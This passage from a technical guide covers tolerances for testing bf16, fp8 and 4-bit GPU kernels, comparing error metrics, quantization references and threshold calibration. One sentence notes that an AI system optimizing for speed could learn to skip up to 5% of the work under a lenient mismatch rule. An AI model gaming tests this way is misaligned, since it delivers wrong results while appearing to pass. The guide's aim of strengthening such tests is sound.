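- Maximum relative error: max |e_i| / |r_i|. One reference value close to zero can make this huge for a correct kernel.
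- Distance in spacings: the number of steps from k_i to r_i through the format's representable numbers. It also becomes very large near zero.
- Share of mismatched elements: the fraction that fail a per-element test such as allclose. It doesn't depend on how wrong those elements are.

The other four combine the errors of all elements:

- Root-mean-square (RMS) error: √(Σe_i² / N). A large error in a few elements almost disappears in the average.
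- Relative Frobenius norm error: √(Σe_i²) / √(Σr_i²), which is the RMS error divided by the RMS of the reference. It doesn't depend on the scale of the output, but a few wrong elements still have little effect.
- Cosine similarity: Σk_i r_i / (√(Σk_i²) × √(Σr_i²)). Multiplying the whole output by a positive constant leaves it unchanged.
- Symmetric difference: 1 − 2Σk_i r_i / Σ(k_i² + r_i²). It responds to a wrong scale, but a few wrong elements again have little effect.

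Sarkar measures distance in spacings by numbering the format's values in order and subtracting one value's number from the other's. bf16 has 16,256 steps between 0 and 1, and 13,696 of them lie below 2^-20, or about one millionth. An output of 0 is therefore almost as far from one millionth as from 1. The measure works well away from zero, because a correct bf16 kernel normally returns either the right value or its neighbour.

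A cosine similarity threshold close to 1 can still allow large errors. For small random errors, 1 minus the cosine similarity is about half the square of the relative norm error, so a cosine similarity of 0.999 corresponds to a relative norm error of about 4.5%, and 0.99 to about 14%.

### The symmetric difference in DeepGEMM's tests

DeepGEMM is DeepSeek's library of matrix multiplication kernels. Its tests use a function called calc_diff, and vLLM's *deep_gemm* module contains a version that converts both tensors to fp64 and returns the symmetric difference. According to a comment in the code, DeepGEMM's kernels have "noticeable per-element error" on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, which makes assert_close fail. vLLM therefore compares whole tensors until the kernels become more accurate.

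The measure simplifies to Σe_i² / Σ(k_i² + r_i²), so it is sensitive to scale, unlike cosine similarity, even though the comment calls it "cosine-style". If every output is twice its reference value, the measure is 0.2, while the cosine similarity is still 1.

Hugging Face's *test_core.py*, a copy of DeepGEMM's tests, requires a symmetric difference below 0.001 for fp8 matrix products. A later port by Hugging Face raises the limit to 0.01 if one input matrix is in a 4-bit format and 0.02 if both are. These limits correspond to relative norm errors of about 4.5%, 14% and 20%.

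The reference multiplies the original bf16 matrices, so the measured difference includes the error from rounding the inputs to fp8. By a rough estimate, this rounding alone produces about 0.0007. The remaining 0.0003 can hide two rows of zeros in an output with 4,096 rows, or a uniform scaling error of about 2%. The same file also tests outputs with 64 rows, where an equally serious fault, one row of zeros, adds about 0.008 and fails because it makes up a larger share of the output.

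One of the file's tests reduces this dilution by computing calc_diff separately for each group of matrices. Another has the comment "TODO: make a stronger test".

### Small outputs and large offsets

Relative aggregate measures catch the all-zero softmax output that passes allclose, because its relative norm error is exactly 1 however small the reference values are. For the softmax over 393,216 elements, replacing every element with the mean gives an error of 0.28, which also exceeds any reasonable threshold.

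Log-softmax has the opposite problem. On the same inputs, its values have a standard deviation of only 0.29 around a mean of −12.9. A kernel that writes the mean everywhere fails allclose at 10^-2, but its relative norm error is 2.2% and its symmetric difference is 0.00025, a quarter of DeepGEMM's fp8 limit. Dividing the RMS error by the reference's standard deviation instead of its RMS gives this kernel an error of 1, so the test rejects it.

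### Four faults in the same output

The next comparison uses a 4,096 × 4,096 output of standard normal values. Such an output could come from the earlier 4,096-term matrix multiplication, with each result divided by 64 before the bf16 store. The correct kernel has an fp32 accumulator, and each faulty version makes one change to its results:

- One row contains only zeros.
- Every element is twice as large as it should be.
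- One element is 11 instead of 1.
- Every element is 0.002 too large before the store.

The table includes two measures of bias. The mean signed error is Σe_i / N. The fitted scale, Σk_i r_i / Σr_i², is the factor by which to multiply the reference to best fit the output. The values are calculated estimates, and the thresholds are illustrative. Bold marks a fault that the threshold detects.

| Measure | Threshold | Correct kernel | Zeroed row | Factor of two | One wrong element | Bias of 0.002 |
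|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute error | 0.02 | 0.016 | **3.8** | **5.5** | **10** | 0.018 |
| Maximum relative error | none usable | tens | tens | tens | tens | tens of thousands |
| Maximum distance in spacings | none usable | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Mismatches at atol = rtol = 10^-2 | 0 | 0 | **0.024%** | **99%** | **1 element** | 0 |
| Relative norm error (here also RMS error) | 0.02 | 0.0017 | 0.016 | **1** | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
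| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00012 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |
| Symmetric difference | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00012 | **0.2** | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |
| Mean signed error (magnitude) | 0.001 | below 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | **0.002** |
| Fitted scale − 1 (magnitude) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0002 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the row gives a relative norm error of 1/64 and a cosine similarity of about 0.9999. The norm error is 1/64 because the row contains 1/4,096 of the squared magnitude. The factor of two does not affect cosine similarity, which would be exactly 1 without the rounding.

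Maximum relative error and maximum distance in spacings are useless here, because a few correct outputs near zero determine both. Accumulation error changes the sign of about six of these outputs. The median distance would still reveal the factor of two, because it moves almost every output by 128 spacings.

The bias is hard to see in a single element because it is smaller than many of the legitimate rounding errors. Averaging over 16.8 million elements makes it obvious because the rounding errors mostly cancel and the bias doesn't.

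The correct kernel's relative norm error of 0.0017 barely changes from one random input to another, so a tighter aggregate threshold of 0.002 would still pass it while rejecting all four faulty versions. But that threshold would also reject a kernel with one extra bf16 rounding, which raises the error to about 0.0023, even if the precision plan allows that rounding.

ferrum-testkit's *Module op_diff*, part of a Rust testing library, uses a tight threshold of this kind. It divides the mean squared error by the mean square of the reference, which gives the square of the relative norm error. The approach follows the tests of llama.cpp, a program for running language models. ferrum-testkit allows 10^-7 for fp32 and 10^-6 for fp16. A zeroed row in the example would exceed the fp16 limit more than 200 times over, but a single element of ordinary size replaced by zero would add only 6 × 10^-8 and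 pass.

Tests can also avoid most of the dilution by computing the relative norm error separately for each row. The zeroed row then has an error of 1 instead of 1/64, and the row with the wrong element has an error of about 0.16. A zeroed column would still add only 1/64 to each row's error, so the tester should repeat the calculation for columns.

### Scaling the error by a magnitude

A magnitude-aware test replaces the fixed atol with a small fraction τ of a size that the test computes from its own data:

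|e_i| ≤ τ × s_i

The scale s_i can be the RMS of the reference row, the largest magnitude in the reference output, or the sum of the magnitudes of the terms that produce element i.

AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, written for Amazon's AI chips, describe a test that divides the largest absolute error by the largest reference magnitude and compares the result with a single threshold. According to the guidelines, this method is widely used in industry.

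All three scales solve the problem of isolated outputs near zero. A correct value of 10^-7 in a row whose RMS is 1 gets the same allowance as its neighbours. This is reasonable for a matrix product, where an output near zero is usually the sum of terms as large as those in the other outputs.

Only scaling the error by the sum of term magnitudes handles cancellation in general. In the earlier sum of 256, 1, 1, 1 and −258, a legitimate bf16 loop returned −2 instead of 1, an error of 3. If every output in a tensor is this sum, the row's RMS and the output's maximum are both 1, so the error is 300% of either. The term magnitudes add up to 517, so the error is only 0.6% of their sum. The worst-case dot-product bound given earlier uses this scale for the same reason.

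For a matrix product, computing this scale takes a second multiplication with the absolute values of the inputs. The tester also has to choose a much smaller τ. In the 4,096-term example, the term magnitudes sum to about 2,600, so a τ of 1% would allow an error of 26 in outputs that are typically around 64. τ should reflect the accumulator's precision, with a separate allowance for rounding in the final store.

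Scaling by the maximum can let large errors pass when the output contains an outlier. If one correct value in the standard normal output is 1,000, a τ of 1% allows an error of 10 in every element. A kernel that computes the outlier correctly and writes zeros everywhere else passes. With row scaling, the outlier raises the RMS of its own row to about 16 and leaves the other rows unchanged, so the same kernel fails.

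Row scaling works less well when the outliers fall in the same columns of every row. One of Shi's input families multiplies 1% of the channels by 20. In an output with this pattern, those channels would contribute 80% of the sum of squares and raise each row's RMS from 1 to 2.2. The tolerance for the ordinary columns would then be more than twice as large as necessary. Scaling by each column's RMS would avoid this.

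The proposal for AMD's aiter library combines scaling by the maximum with a relative term:

rtol = f × max(u_c, u_o, K × u_acc)

atol = f × 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ × max(u_c, 2u_o, K × u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the computation, output and accumulator formats, K is the number of terms in the sum, and f is a safety factor. In the standard normal example, f = 1 gives an atol of 0.031, twice the correct kernel's largest error.

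Shi tested the formula with f = 1 against same-format PyTorch references. The formula detected 83 of 124 mutants, more than any of the other three fixed checks. It rejected 3.3% of correct Liger runs and 8.7% of correct Unsloth runs, but 97% of correct vLLM runs. It also rejected 54 of 80 correct fp32 SwiGLU runs, probably because it has no term for the error of approximate exponentials.

On normalization rows with almost no variance, the formula rejected none of 360 correct runs, while a fixed tolerance of 10^-2 rejected 24%. This is probably because gradients become very large in such rows, which raises the maximum and therefore the tolerance. In a tensor that mixes these rows with ordinary ones, the ordinary rows would get the larger tolerance too.

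### Allowing a share of mismatches

Some tests allow a fixed share of a kernel's output elements to exceed the tolerance. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues), a benchmark based on kernels from language-model serving, applies such a rule to low-precision kernels. Ordinary kernels must satisfy the allclose inequality at every element and return no NaN or infinity. For low-precision kernels, at least a fraction ρ of the elements must satisfy the inequality, with 0.95 given as an example. The benchmark's documentation uses the same value in a sample configuration for mixture-of-experts kernels, with default tolerances of atol = rtol = 10^-2.

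Xing and colleagues prefer this rule to "a single loose global tolerance", and correct kernels can produce rare outliers. If a kernel rounds an intermediate value to fp8, a tiny difference before rounding can move the result to the neighbouring fp8 number, up to 12.5% away. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a near-tie between experts' routing scores can send a token to a different expert and change its entire output row.

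The rule also lets the tester set a tighter tolerance for most elements. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 95% of them fall within about 2σ, but a tolerance that covers all 16.8 million errors must be about 5.5σ.

The paper justifies the rule by saying that low-precision arithmetic causes systematically larger errors, but larger errors throughout the output call for a larger per-element tolerance. If most errors exceed the per-element tolerance, a correct kernel will fail even when the test allows 5% of elements to mismatch.

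The main objection is that those 5% can contain anything. In a 4,096 × 4,096 output they amount to 838,860 elements, enough for 204 complete rows of zeros. A kernel that works in tiles 128 columns wide could return garbage for the last tile of every row and pass, because those columns make up only 3.1% of the output. An AI system that optimizes for speed could also learn to skip up to 5% of the work.

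Localized faults of this kind are realistic. When a tensor's size isn't a multiple of the tile size, the kernel uses a tail mask to mark which positions in the last tile contain real data. In Sarkar's tests, a softmax kernel with a faulty tail mask failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases and on none of 10 with regular shapes. In 41 of Shi's 124 mutants, the tail mask is shifted by one position, although this count partly reflects how often the mutation rule applied. If such a shift corrupts only the last of 4,096 columns, it affects 0.024% of the output, about 1/200 of what the 95% rule permits.

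A second limit removes much of this risk while keeping the tighter tolerance. For example, the test could require 95% of the errors to be within 2σ and every error to be within 6σ. A wrong row or tile then fails the test unless all its errors are within 6σ.

The test can also count mismatches separately for each row and tile. If 0.1% of elements legitimately mismatch at random, a row of 4,096 has about four mismatches, and 40 would be a clear sign of a fault. This reasoning fails when the kernel routes a token to a different expert than the reference does, because the whole row changes. The tester can then check the expert selection separately and compute the reference using the kernel's selection.

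### Combining several checks

Validation notes for an attention kernel on Hugging Face list three conditions: finite output, relative norm error below 0.02, and maximum absolute error below 0.02. In the standard normal example, these conditions would reject the zeroed row, the factor of two and the wrong element, but accept the bias of 0.002.

A test that accepts an output for meeting either of two conditions can miss serious errors. Test code by Huawei (2026) divides the RMS error by the reference's RMS, but accepts the output without checking this ratio if no element's absolute error exceeds 10^-6. This avoids rejecting harmless noise when the reference is zero. But the same rule would accept an all-zero output from a softmax whose rows were about four times as long as KernelBench's, because every correct value would then be below 10^-6.

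A stronger test requires the kernel to pass three kinds of check on the same output:

- A limit on every element, |e_i| ≤ rtol × |r_i| + τ × (RMS of the reference row), with a small floor for rows that are entirely zero. This detects zeroed rows, wrong tiles and single wrong elements.
- A limit on the relative norm error of each row and each column. This detects moderate errors spread over many elements. In the standard normal example, adding or subtracting 0.01 at random throughout a row passes allclose at 10^-2, but gives the row a relative norm error of 0.01, six times the usual value.
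- Limits on the mean signed error and the fitted scale. A convenient form of the first is to divide the mean error by the RMS error. In the example, this ratio is about 0.0002 for the correct kernel and 0.77 for the kernel with the bias of 0.002.

The fitted scale can also detect a kernel that truncates its bf16 outputs instead of rounding them. Truncation makes positive outputs too small and negative outputs too large, so the errors cancel in the mean, but it lowers the fitted scale to about 0.997 in the standard normal example. Per-element tolerances often miss this fault because they must allow errors of a similar size. Of 11 truncation mutants that Shi made from Liger kernels, the best of the four fixed checks detected only 3. The limits on bias need some margin because correct kernels can also have small systematic biases.

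Each additional check can also reject correct kernels. The chance that a correct kernel fails at least one check is at most the sum of the checks' false-alarm rates, so three checks with a rate of 0.1% each have a combined rate of at most 0.3%.

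## Tolerances for bf16, fp8 and 4-bit kernels

Rounding error enters a low-precision kernel's output at up to four points. Quantization rounds the inputs to a small format, usually after dividing them by a scale. A cast may round an intermediate result. The accumulator rounds or truncates the running sum, and the final store rounds the output. For each error, the tester has to decide whether to reproduce it in the reference or allow for it in the tolerance. Reproducing an error removes it from the comparison and allows a tighter tolerance, but the test no longer checks the step that caused it.

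The next table uses the earlier matrix multiplication, with 4,096 terms, standard normal inputs and an output standard deviation of 64. The inputs are now in fp8 (E4M3) and the output is in bf16. The errors are rough estimates.

| Source | Typical error per output | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized inputs | 2.4 | Give the reference the same fp8 values and test the quantizer separately |
| Intermediate cast to fp8, if there is one | 1.7 | Reproduce it if the value before the cast is accurate |
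| Accumulator | 0.00007 in fp32, more on some GPUs | Absorb it |
| Final store in bf16 | 0.11 | Absorb it |

Intermediate casts are the hardest case because two correct kernels can round the same value to different grid points. Suppose the kernels' values typically differ by d before the cast, and neighbouring grid points are h apart. After the cast, a fraction d/h of the elements differ by a full step, and the RMS difference is about √(d × h). In E4M3, h averages about 9% of the value. If the values agree to one part in a million before the cast, as in fp32, the RMS difference after it is only 0.03%, compared with 2.7% if the reference omits the cast. If they agree only to 0.2%, as after a bf16 rounding, the RMS difference is 1.3%, so including the cast in the reference only halves the error.

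### An fp8 matrix product checked two ways

E4M3 rounding changes a standard normal input by about 2.7% of its typical size. When both matrices are in fp8, the errors combine to 3.8% of a typical output. The comparison includes this error if the reference multiplies the original inputs, but not if it converts the kernel's fp8 inputs to fp64 and multiplies those.

| | Original inputs | Same fp8 inputs |
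|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| Allowance needed for an output just above 64 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Relative norm error | 3.8% | 0.17% |
| Typical error if the kernel drops one product from every output | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The allowance of 13 covers the largest error among 16.8 million outputs, but a kernel could replace one output in six with zero without exceeding it. When the reference uses the same fp8 inputs as the kernel, an rtol of 2^-8 (0.004) covers rounding in the final store, and a small atol covers error in the accumulator. This makes the threshold for an output near 64 about 50 times tighter. The missing product hardly changes the error in the first column but increases it ninefold in the second.

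Computing the reference from the quantized inputs helps even more with 4-bit formats. When both matrices are quantized to 4 bits in blocks of 16, the typical error is about 9 against a reference computed from the original inputs. It stays at 0.11 against a reference computed from the same 4-bit inputs.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) follows the same rule for 16-bit kernels, rounding the inputs and parameters once to the kernel's format and then computing the reference in fp32. For a single bf16 operation with an fp32 accumulator, an rtol of 0.004 is again enough to cover the rounding error from storing the result in bf16. Chained operators need a larger rtol.

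Shi's parity check includes the quantizer in the reference, while the accuracy check must allow for quantization error. In simulations of the accuracy check on correct fp8 and 4-bit matrix products, the worst element's error was a median of only 22–27% of its tolerance, compared with 88% for ordinary matrix products.

### Scales, MXFP4 and NVFP4

The smallest positive E4M3 number is about 0.002, so a tensor of gradients around 10^-5 would round to zero. To avoid this, a quantizer divides the tensor by a scale before rounding, often the tensor's largest magnitude divided by 448. The kernel multiplies the result by the scale afterwards.

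A per-tensor scale is one number for the whole tensor, so a single outlier determines it. Per-row scaling gives each row of the first matrix and each column of the second its own scale. These scales are constant within each sum, so the kernel can apply them at the end. Per-block scales change within the sum, so the kernel has to apply them to partial sums.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained largely in fp8, uses per-block scales. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), each scale covers either a 1 × 128 strip or a 128 × 128 square of values. Normalization, attention and a few other sensitive operations stay in higher precision. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that this approach, with high-precision accumulation, reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with bf16 in training experiments. Individual fp8 products can still differ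 from the unquantized ones by several percent.

The 4-bit formats depend more heavily on scales, because each element can have only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In MXFP4, each block of 32 elements shares a power-of-two scale. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale, and adds one fp32 scale for the whole tensor.

An outlier in a 4-bit block causes many of the block's other values to round to zero. If an NVFP4 block contains the value 20 and 15 standard normal numbers, the scale is about 20/6, or 3.3. About 60% of the other values are then below 0.83 in magnitude and round to zero. Blocks without an outlier keep their smaller scales, so they are unaffected.

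A tolerance that allows for quantization error therefore has to vary by block. Shi sets each element's tolerance to half the grid spacing at its scaled value, multiplied by the scale, plus any clipping error if the value is too large for the format.

The precision plan also has to include the rule for choosing each block's scale. If the largest value in an MXFP4 block is 7, a scale of 1 clips it to 6, while a scale of 2 rounds it to 8. The scale also affects the other values in the block. For example, 1.5 is exact with a scale of 1 but rounds to 2 with a scale of 2. A kernel and reference that use different rules can therefore disagree by a third on such elements, even though neither has a bug.

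### What a quantized-input reference does not test

If the kernel and the reference receive the same quantized values, a wrong scale, missing clipping or incorrect rounding affects both equally, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. An older version of PyTorch's *test matmul cuda*, from the Android source tree, has this problem. A helper function multiplies each input by its scale, but then ignores the result and converts the unscaled input to fp8. Both the kernel and the reference later divide by the scale, so they agree.

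The mistake also makes the outputs tiny. The test multiplies small matrices of standard normal values, with 16 terms in each sum, and each scale is roughly 140. After the unnecessary divisions, a typical output on an NVIDIA GPU is about 0.0002. The test sets atol and rtol to 0.07 for 16-bit outputs and 0.002 for fp32 outputs, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass in either case.

The quantizer therefore needs its own test, and the choice of reference matters there too. PyTorch's *test fp8* converts random numbers between 0 and 1 to fp8 and back, then compares them with the originals at atol = rtol = 0.5. An output of all zeros passes, because the error for an original value x is then x itself, which never exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 + 0.5x in that range. Correct rounding gives a maximum error of about 0.03 for E4M3 and 0.06 for E5M2.

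PyTorch's *test_fp8.py* compares a compiled fp8 cast with PyTorch's ordinary fp8 cast, with a tolerance of 0.01. For magnitudes of 0.125 or more, neighbouring fp8 numbers are further apart than this tolerance, so the two casts must agree exactly. Requiring exact agreement is reasonable because both casts only round the same number.

For block formats, the tester can compare the scales first and then the quantized elements. A loose comparison with the original inputs is also useful, because it catches mistakes that the quantizer and reference share.

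A kernel can also read the wrong block's scale. If every block contains similar random numbers, the scales are nearly equal and the mistake may change the output little or not at all. *test dot scaled*, a test for block-scaled matrix multiplication, avoids this by drawing the scales' exponents at random. Its reference receives the same quantized values and scales as the kernel, which allows an rtol of 0.01 and an atol of 0.00001.

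### Counting grid steps in quantized outputs

Some kernels also quantize their output. NVIDIA's *FP8 computations with nvmath-python* gives the formula for an fp8 matrix product as

D = scale_D × ((scale_A × A) × (scale_B × B)),

where scale_D brings the result back into fp8 range before the store. E4M3 numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart, so 12.49 becomes 12 and 12.51 becomes 13. A harmless difference of 0.02 before the store becomes a difference of 8%, which an rtol of 0.05 rejects.

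A tolerance measured in steps between adjacent representable values suits these outputs better. The tester rounds the fp64 reference to the output format and requires every element of the kernel's output to be within one step of it. Step counts are more usable here than in bf16 because E4M3 has only eight steps between 0 and 0.0156, while bf16 has thousands.

The one-step limit is not enough by itself, because it accepts an output in which every element is one step too high, an error of 6–12%. The test also needs a limit on the share of elements that differ at all. The formula d/h predicts that share. In the 4,096-term example with an fp32 accumulator and an E4M3 output, two correct kernels would disagree on about one in 80,000 of the outputs between 64 and 128, where the spacing is 8. A mismatch rate of 1% would therefore indicate a fault.

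Shi's rounding-interval check is stricter. If v is the exact value before the store and B is the largest error allowed at that point, the stored output o must satisfy

round(v − B) ≤ o ≤ round(v + B).

With B = 0.05, an exact value of 12.3 permits only 12, while 12.48 permits 12 or 13. The check can therefore detect a kernel that truncates instead of rounding. Such a kernel stores 12 for 12.9, which is within one step of the correct 13 but is not permitted. Shi shows that when B is at most an eighth of the spacing, the check rejects a truncated element with probability of about one quarter or more, assuming that values are spread evenly between grid points. A truncating kernel with many outputs is therefore almost certain to fail.

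In a low-precision format, a kernel's output can match the reference exactly even when the kernel is wrong. One test in *test matmul cuda* multiplies matrices filled with 0.5, once without scales and once with scales of 1.5 and 0.66, and requires the two results to be equal. The unscaled result is 4 and the scaled result is 3.96, which fp8 rounds to 4, so a kernel that ignored both scales would also pass.

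Comparison is also harder when the kernel calculates the output scale from its own results. A tiny difference in a block's largest value can then move the scale to the next permitted value, which in MXFP4 is a factor of two away, and every quantized element in the block may change. Shi widens the permitted range of scales to allow for this. A simpler approach is to check that a correct kernel could produce the kernel's scale, then quantize the reference with that scale before counting steps.

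### fp8 accumulation on tensor cores

An fp8 kernel can accumulate with much less precision than its fp32 output suggests. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the tensor cores in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, add 32 products at a time. They truncate these products as they do 16-bit products, but keep only the highest 14 bits of each, and they store the running sum with 14-bit precision. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the same limit as 13 fraction bits, not counting the leading 1.

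DeepSeek's kernels reduce the error by summing only 128 products at a time on the tensor core, then adding each partial sum to an fp32 total outside it. This helps a lot when the inputs are positive. If the inputs in the 4,096-term example are uniform between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the exact sum is about 1,024. Once the running total passes 512, the tensor core drops the bits of each product worth less than 1/16. By a rough estimate, truncation removes about 7% of the sum. With DeepSeek's method, each partial sum reaches only about 32, and the loss is below 0.3%. With standard normal inputs, the truncation error is probably no larger than the rounding error of a bf16 store, even without the fp32 total.

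PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought* confirmed the limit on an H100, using a Triton kernel to zero the lowest bits of each tensor-core result. Zeroing up to 10 of the 23 stored fraction bits changed nothing, which suggests that those bits were already zero. An Ada-generation GPU behaved the same way.

Newer GPUs are more precise. Khattak and Mikaitis measured the following for fp8 inputs and fp32 output:

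| GPU | Instruction | Products added at once | Fraction bits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S (Ada) | mma | 16 | 13 |
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | wgmma | 32 | 13 |
| H100, H200, B200 | mma, which converts fp8 to fp16 | 16 | 25 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | tcgen05 | 32 | 25 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | mma | 32 | 25 |

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) independently found reduced fp8 precision on Hopper and Ada and higher precision on Blackwell. It also examined AMD's CDNA3 GPUs, whose bf16 and fp16 instructions round asymmetrically and can bias a sum. AMD uses a modified rounding method for fp8 that reduces this problem.

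NVIDIA guarantees less than these measurements show. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's instruction manual specifies at least single precision for mma on the RTX PRO 6000, but less than single precision for accumulating fp8 products with Hopper's wgmma. The manual gives no precision for the B200's tcgen05 instructions. The paper's tests on a B200 gave exact sums of integers up to 2^24, as an fp32 accumulator would. Since NVIDIA doesn't guarantee this, a tester should repeat the measurement on new hardware.

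Accumulation precision can differ between kernels on the same GPU model. In PyTorch's experiment on an H100, the Triton compiler used the fp8 instruction for one kernel, but switched to the more precise fp16 instruction when the number of threads changed. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, also has a setting for fast fp8 accumulation, which trades accuracy for speed according to the forum thread *What does the `use_fast_accum` option do in `torch._scaled_mm`*. PyTorch's documentation limits the setting to Hopper GPUs. The precision plan should therefore state how many products a kernel may add before it moves the partial sum to fp32.

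### Thresholds in current fp8 tests

The ROCm test mentioned earlier, from PyTorch's tests for AMD GPUs, uses rtol = 0.05 and atol = 0.07. In the thread *[ROCm][CI] fp8 acceptable accuracy threshold*, the developer who had questioned these values cites PyTorch's article about accumulators and similar fp8 tests for NVIDIA GPUs as reasons to accept them.

Neither reason explains the tolerance values. The article measures how many bits an NVIDIA accumulator keeps and doesn't derive a tolerance. Keeping 13 fraction bits causes an error of about 0.01% in a single addition, and the error approaches 5% only in long sums of mostly positive terms. The second reason shows only that other tests use similar values.

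When the kernel and reference share the same fp8 inputs and the output is in bf16, the comparison involves no fp8 rounding. Rounding the output to bf16 requires an rtol of only 0.004, so an rtol of 0.05 is about 13 times too large for a kernel with an accurate accumulator. The 0.05 may have begun as an allowance for one fp8 rounding, since it is close to the unit roundoff of E4M3, 0.0625.

If the reference receives the original inputs, the same tolerance is too tight. In the 4,096-term example, it allows an error of 3.3 for an output of 64, while the typical error from quantizing the inputs is 2.4. About one in six such outputs would fail, as would most outputs near zero. A tolerance for an fp8 kernel therefore means little unless the test also specifies which inputs the reference receives.

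### Detecting an unrequested precision downgrade

A kernel can run faster by using less precision than its plan requires. Tolerance checks often miss this; the miss rate for precision faults in KernelBench was 78.6%. A better threshold can separate permitted from downgraded arithmetic only if the largest error from the permitted version is smaller than the smallest error from the downgraded one. The tester can check this by running both versions on the same inputs, with several summation orders for each, and comparing the errors.

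The next table compares three ways of computing the 4,096-term product from fp32 inputs. Each entry is the typical error relative to an fp64 reference:

| Output format | fp32 throughout | Inputs rounded to TF32 | bf16 accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00007 | 0.02 | 5 |
| bf16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 5 |
| fp8 E4M3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 |

With an fp32 output, checking the output is enough to distinguish fp32 arithmetic from TF32. The largest error among 16.8 million correct outputs is about 0.0004, so a maximum-error limit of 0.001 accepts fp32 and rejects TF32. The tolerance still has to suit the size of the outputs, because if the kernel divides them by 64, the typical TF32 error is only 0.0003. *MKEvolve* tests fp32 kernels at atol = rtol = 10^-4, which would reject TF32 here, while KernelBench's older setting of 10^-2 would accept it.

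Storing the output in bf16 adds rounding error about six times as large as the TF32 error, so a check with a per-element tolerance misses the TF32 error. A bf16 accumulator is still easy to detect because its error is much larger than the rounding error from the store.

Counting mismatches can sometimes reveal whether a kernel used fp32 or TF32 arithmetic, even after its outputs are rounded to bf16. If the reference is an fp64 result rounded once to bf16, about 0.01% of outputs between 64 and 128 will differ from it with fp32 arithmetic, and about 3% with TF32. The difference is obvious in a large matrix, but with only 100 such outputs, the tester would expect about three mismatches from TF32 and could see none. With an fp8 output, the TF32 mismatch rate falls to about 0.2%.

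If the plan permits less precise arithmetic, the threshold must be loose enough to accept the resulting error, so the test can't detect when that arithmetic is used. *test matmul cuda* checks ordinary matrix products at atol = rtol = 0.1. When it allows the library to use reduced precision for the sums, it raises rtol to 0.2 and atol to 0.7 for fp16 or 10 for bf16. A test that always used these looser tolerances would be unlikely to detect an unrequested switch to reduced precision.

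Some reductions in precision can't be detected from the output. Shi points out that a check that accepts every correct output must also accept a faulty kernel's result if a correct kernel could have returned it. In Shi's experiments, rounding a loss value one extra time kept the result within tolerance on every input tested.

The tester can then compile a test version of the kernel that stores its result in fp32. This removes the rounding that hid the difference, provided the change doesn't make the compiler choose other instructions. Shah and Shrestha test the accumulator separately, by giving the kernel fp16 inputs and checking that it still keeps an fp32 running total. A profiler can also list the instructions the GPU executed, which is how PyTorch's researchers found that their fp8 kernel had switched to fp16 instructions.

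## Setting tolerances from measured runs

A tester who has kernels known to be correct can measure their errors and set the tolerance just above them. This procedure, called calibration, works for any operation and needs no error analysis. But the tolerance accounts only for errors like those in the measured runs.

### The procedure

1. Choose correct kernels, preferably several with different summation orders and tile sizes.
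2. Run them on many inputs, with the shapes, formats and value ranges that the test will use.
3. Compare each output with a reference and record the largest error among its elements.
4. Take a high percentile of the recorded errors, or their maximum.
5. Multiply it by a safety factor to get the tolerance.
6. Run the correct kernels on new inputs to count false alarms, then run faulty kernels to see what the tolerance detects.

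The tester records the largest error in step 3 because a single element outside the tolerance fails the whole run. If the tester instead set the tolerance at the 99th percentile of the pooled errors of all elements, about 168,000 elements of a 4,096 × 4,096 output would exceed it, and every correct run would fail.

### Percentile, maximum or extreme-value estimate

Sarkar sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the runs' largest errors. One unusual run hardly affects the percentile, but 5% of correct runs exceed it. The factor of 1.5 is meant to cover those runs, and whether it does depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

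A second rule sets the tolerance 20% above the largest error observed in 100,000 trials on random positive matrices. Using positive matrices avoids dividing by sums that nearly cancel. Sarkar credits the rule to a 2025 paper by El Arar and colleagues, but his description matches, step for step, a protocol that *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) recommends for new hardware. He cites both papers, so he probably confused them.

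If new runs resemble the n calibration runs, the probability that a new run exceeds the calibration maximum is at most 1/(n + 1). Without a safety margin, this bound is 4.8% after 20 runs and 0.1% after 1,000. The maximum tends to rise as the tester adds runs, and one unusual run can determine it.

Extreme-value theory instead estimates how rare larger errors are. According to Shi, this is the basis of FLEX, a 2021 tool by Dutta and colleagues that repairs unreliable tests in machine-learning projects. In one common version of the theory, the tester picks a high threshold t and fits a curve to the errors above it. If M is a run's largest error and p_t is the share of runs with M above t, then

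P(M > t + y) ≈ p_t × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale of the excesses and ξ describes how slowly the tail shrinks. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes p_t × e^(−y/σ). The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and solves for y.

Suppose 5% of runs exceed t = 0.010, and σ is 0.001. For a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the tolerance is 0.016 if ξ = 0 and 0.028 if ξ = 0.3. Sarkar's rule gives 0.015 in both cases, so its false-alarm rate is about 0.03% if ξ = 0 and 0.24% if ξ = 0.3.

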